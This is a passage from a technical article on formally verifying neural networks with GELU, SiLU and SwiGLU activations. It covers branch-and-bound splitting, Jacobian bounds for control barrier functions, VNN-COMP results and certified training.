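Splitting x at zero solves this problem if the verifier updates the intervals of both factors. On [0, 2], neither factor is negative, so s₁ = v₁ = 0 and the first inequality gives s·v ≥ 0. On [−2, 0], neither factor is positive, and the second inequality gives the same result. But GenBaB would keep the old intervals for z and SiLU(z) after splitting v. The bound for v ≤ 0 would then improve only to −1.21, and removing the rest of the error would take further splits.

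The closest published test of such products is on LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences that multiplies a sigmoid by a tanh or by another value. On an LSTM for MNIST, out of 98 instances on which an attack had failed, Shi and colleagues verified 84 with splitting and 82 without. On two LSTMs for CIFAR-10, splitting raised the counts from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14, out of 100 each. These gains are much smaller than for the ReLU transformers. The products may be one reason, but an LSTM also applies the same layer repeatedly, so errors have more chances to grow. SwiGLU could be harder still, because SiLU, unlike the sigmoid, is unbounded.

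### Bounding derivatives

Some properties concern how fast an output changes rather than its value. In control engineering, a barrier function B assigns a number to each state of a system, such as a robot's position and speed, with B ≥ 0 for the states it certifies as safe. To prove that the system stays among those states, a verifier must bound how fast B changes as the system moves. If B is a neural network, this requires bounds on its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs.

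For a network with one hidden layer, y = W₂·f(W₁x), the chain rule gives

J = W₂·D·W₁

where D is a diagonal matrix containing f′(z) for each hidden neuron. For ReLU, f′(z) is 0 or 1 except at the kink. GELU's derivative, Φ(z) + z·φ(z), is not monotone either, because its lowest and highest values are at −√2 and √2.

A verifier that evaluates GELU's derivative only at the ends of [−2, 2] gets the range [−0.0852, 1.0852]. It could then wrongly certify that the slope never drops below −0.1 on this interval, even though it does at −√2. Evaluating the derivative at ±√2 as well gives the exact range, [−0.1289, 1.1289].

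Lines around the derivative need another case analysis, based on the derivative's own curvature. Differentiating GELU″ gives

GELU‴(z) = z·(z² − 4)·φ(z)

The derivative of GELU therefore has inflection points at −2, 0 and 2, one more than GELU itself. The derivative of SiLU has them at 0 and about ±3.44. A program can't reuse its GELU or SiLU cases for the derivatives, but a method such as SLiR, which needs only a limit on the steepness of the curve, could in principle handle them without new cases.

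*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN bounds Jacobians without a separate algorithm. The software adds the chain-rule calculation to the network, as automatic differentiation does, and then bounds the extended network in the usual way. The tutorial lists GELU as a supported operator but not SiLU, which the software can build from multiplication and the sigmoid.

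Decomposition also loosens bounds on derivatives. On [−2, 2], Φ(z) lies in [0.0228, 0.9772], and multiplying the separate ranges of z and φ(z) gives [−0.7979, 0.7979]. Adding these intervals to bound GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + zφ(z) gives [−0.7751, 1.7751], which is twice as wide as the true range.

In deeper networks, these ranges multiply across layers. If one GELU neuron feeds into another, and each has a derivative between −0.1289 and 1.1289, the product of their derivatives lies in [−0.1455, 1.2744]. The decomposed ranges give [−1.3760, 3.1511] instead.

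*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bounds to preserve some of the connection between layers. It bounds the product of the last two layers' Jacobians, then multiplies in the earlier layers one at a time. For each multiplication, it mixes two sound bounds, as Shi and colleagues do for products inside a network. It can process many regions of the state space in parallel on a graphics processor.

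### What the competitions cover

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares verifiers on shared benchmarks and hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 main track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

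SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tunes bounding lines but never splits, produced 544 proofs. The gap between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN isn't due to splitting alone, because α,β-CROWN also uses other techniques to tighten its bounds and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

These totals provide little evidence about GELU or SiLU. Ladner and colleagues name the activation functions in most of the benchmarks, and none is GELU, SiLU or Swish. GELU or SiLU could still occur in two transformer benchmarks that don't specify the activation function and in four new benchmarks that have no description yet.

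α,β-CROWN's developers based one of the transformer benchmarks on their work on GenBaB. It has two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three. The task is again to prove robustness on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 1/255. The classifiers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while the smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million. The classifiers also use batch normalisation instead of the layer normalisation that is usual in transformers. After training, batch normalisation is a fixed linear function, so it adds no relaxation error.

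Both the number of parameters and the number of inputs limit what can be verified. Another benchmark contains image-generating networks, some of them vision transformers, with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The verifier has to prove that a generated picture shows a vehicle at roughly the requested distance, as judged by a second part of the network. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons.

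α,β-CROWN has also addressed a weakness of the version of GenBaB that Shi and colleagues tested, which keeps most intervals fixed after a split. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include the developers' description of Clip-and-Verify, an addition that tightens intervals in the middle of the network during the search. The developers report that it can cut the running time by more than half for proofs that a controlled system is stable. For GELU and SwiGLU, it could reduce the number of repeated splits, but the stability result doesn't measure that effect.

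Research on transformers also continues outside the competition, for instance in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), a paper on verifying large GPT models.

### Changing the activation or the training

A developer who wants proofs can also choose a network that is easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces GPT-2's GELU with LeakyReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant. Like ReLU, LeakyReLU becomes exactly linear after one split at zero. The paper reports essentially no loss of performance from this change on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

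The comparison starts from a GPT-2 whose attention already uses sparsemax, a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax. It therefore measures the effect of replacing GELU alone, not the total effect of both replacements relative to the original GPT-2.

The paper's small-scale proofs concern a much smaller transformer, with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Its two tasks are choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket. For each task, a solver verified that a small circuit of three or six connections reproduces the model's behaviour on all 128 possible inputs. The paper acknowledges that trying every input would be enough for that part. The solver was needed for other properties, including robustness to continuous disturbances of up to 0.01 in the model's internal values.

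Replacing SiLU with ReLU would help less in a SwiGLU block. After a split at z = 0, the unit outputs zero on one side and z·v on the other. That product is nonlinear, so further splits reduce its relaxation error but don't eliminate it. To get the full benefit of ReLU, the developer would also have to remove the multiplication.

Training can make proofs easier without changing the activation. Certified training includes worst-case bounds in the training loss, so the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. Ladner and colleagues report results for convolutional networks trained this way on CIFAR-10. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only those images for which α,β-CROWN also proved robustness within 1,000 seconds.

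| Perturbation | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

For the network of normal width, training against the larger perturbation reduces standard accuracy by 26 percentage points. The total accuracy lost to certified training depends on how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training, which Ladner and colleagues don't report. The networks are convolutional, so a transformer could lose a different amount.

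At 2/255, the wide network classifies more images correctly but has a lower certified accuracy. It isn't necessarily less robust, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images. If every property that timed out were true, certified accuracy would be 74.61 per cent for the wide network and 72.62 per cent for the other network.
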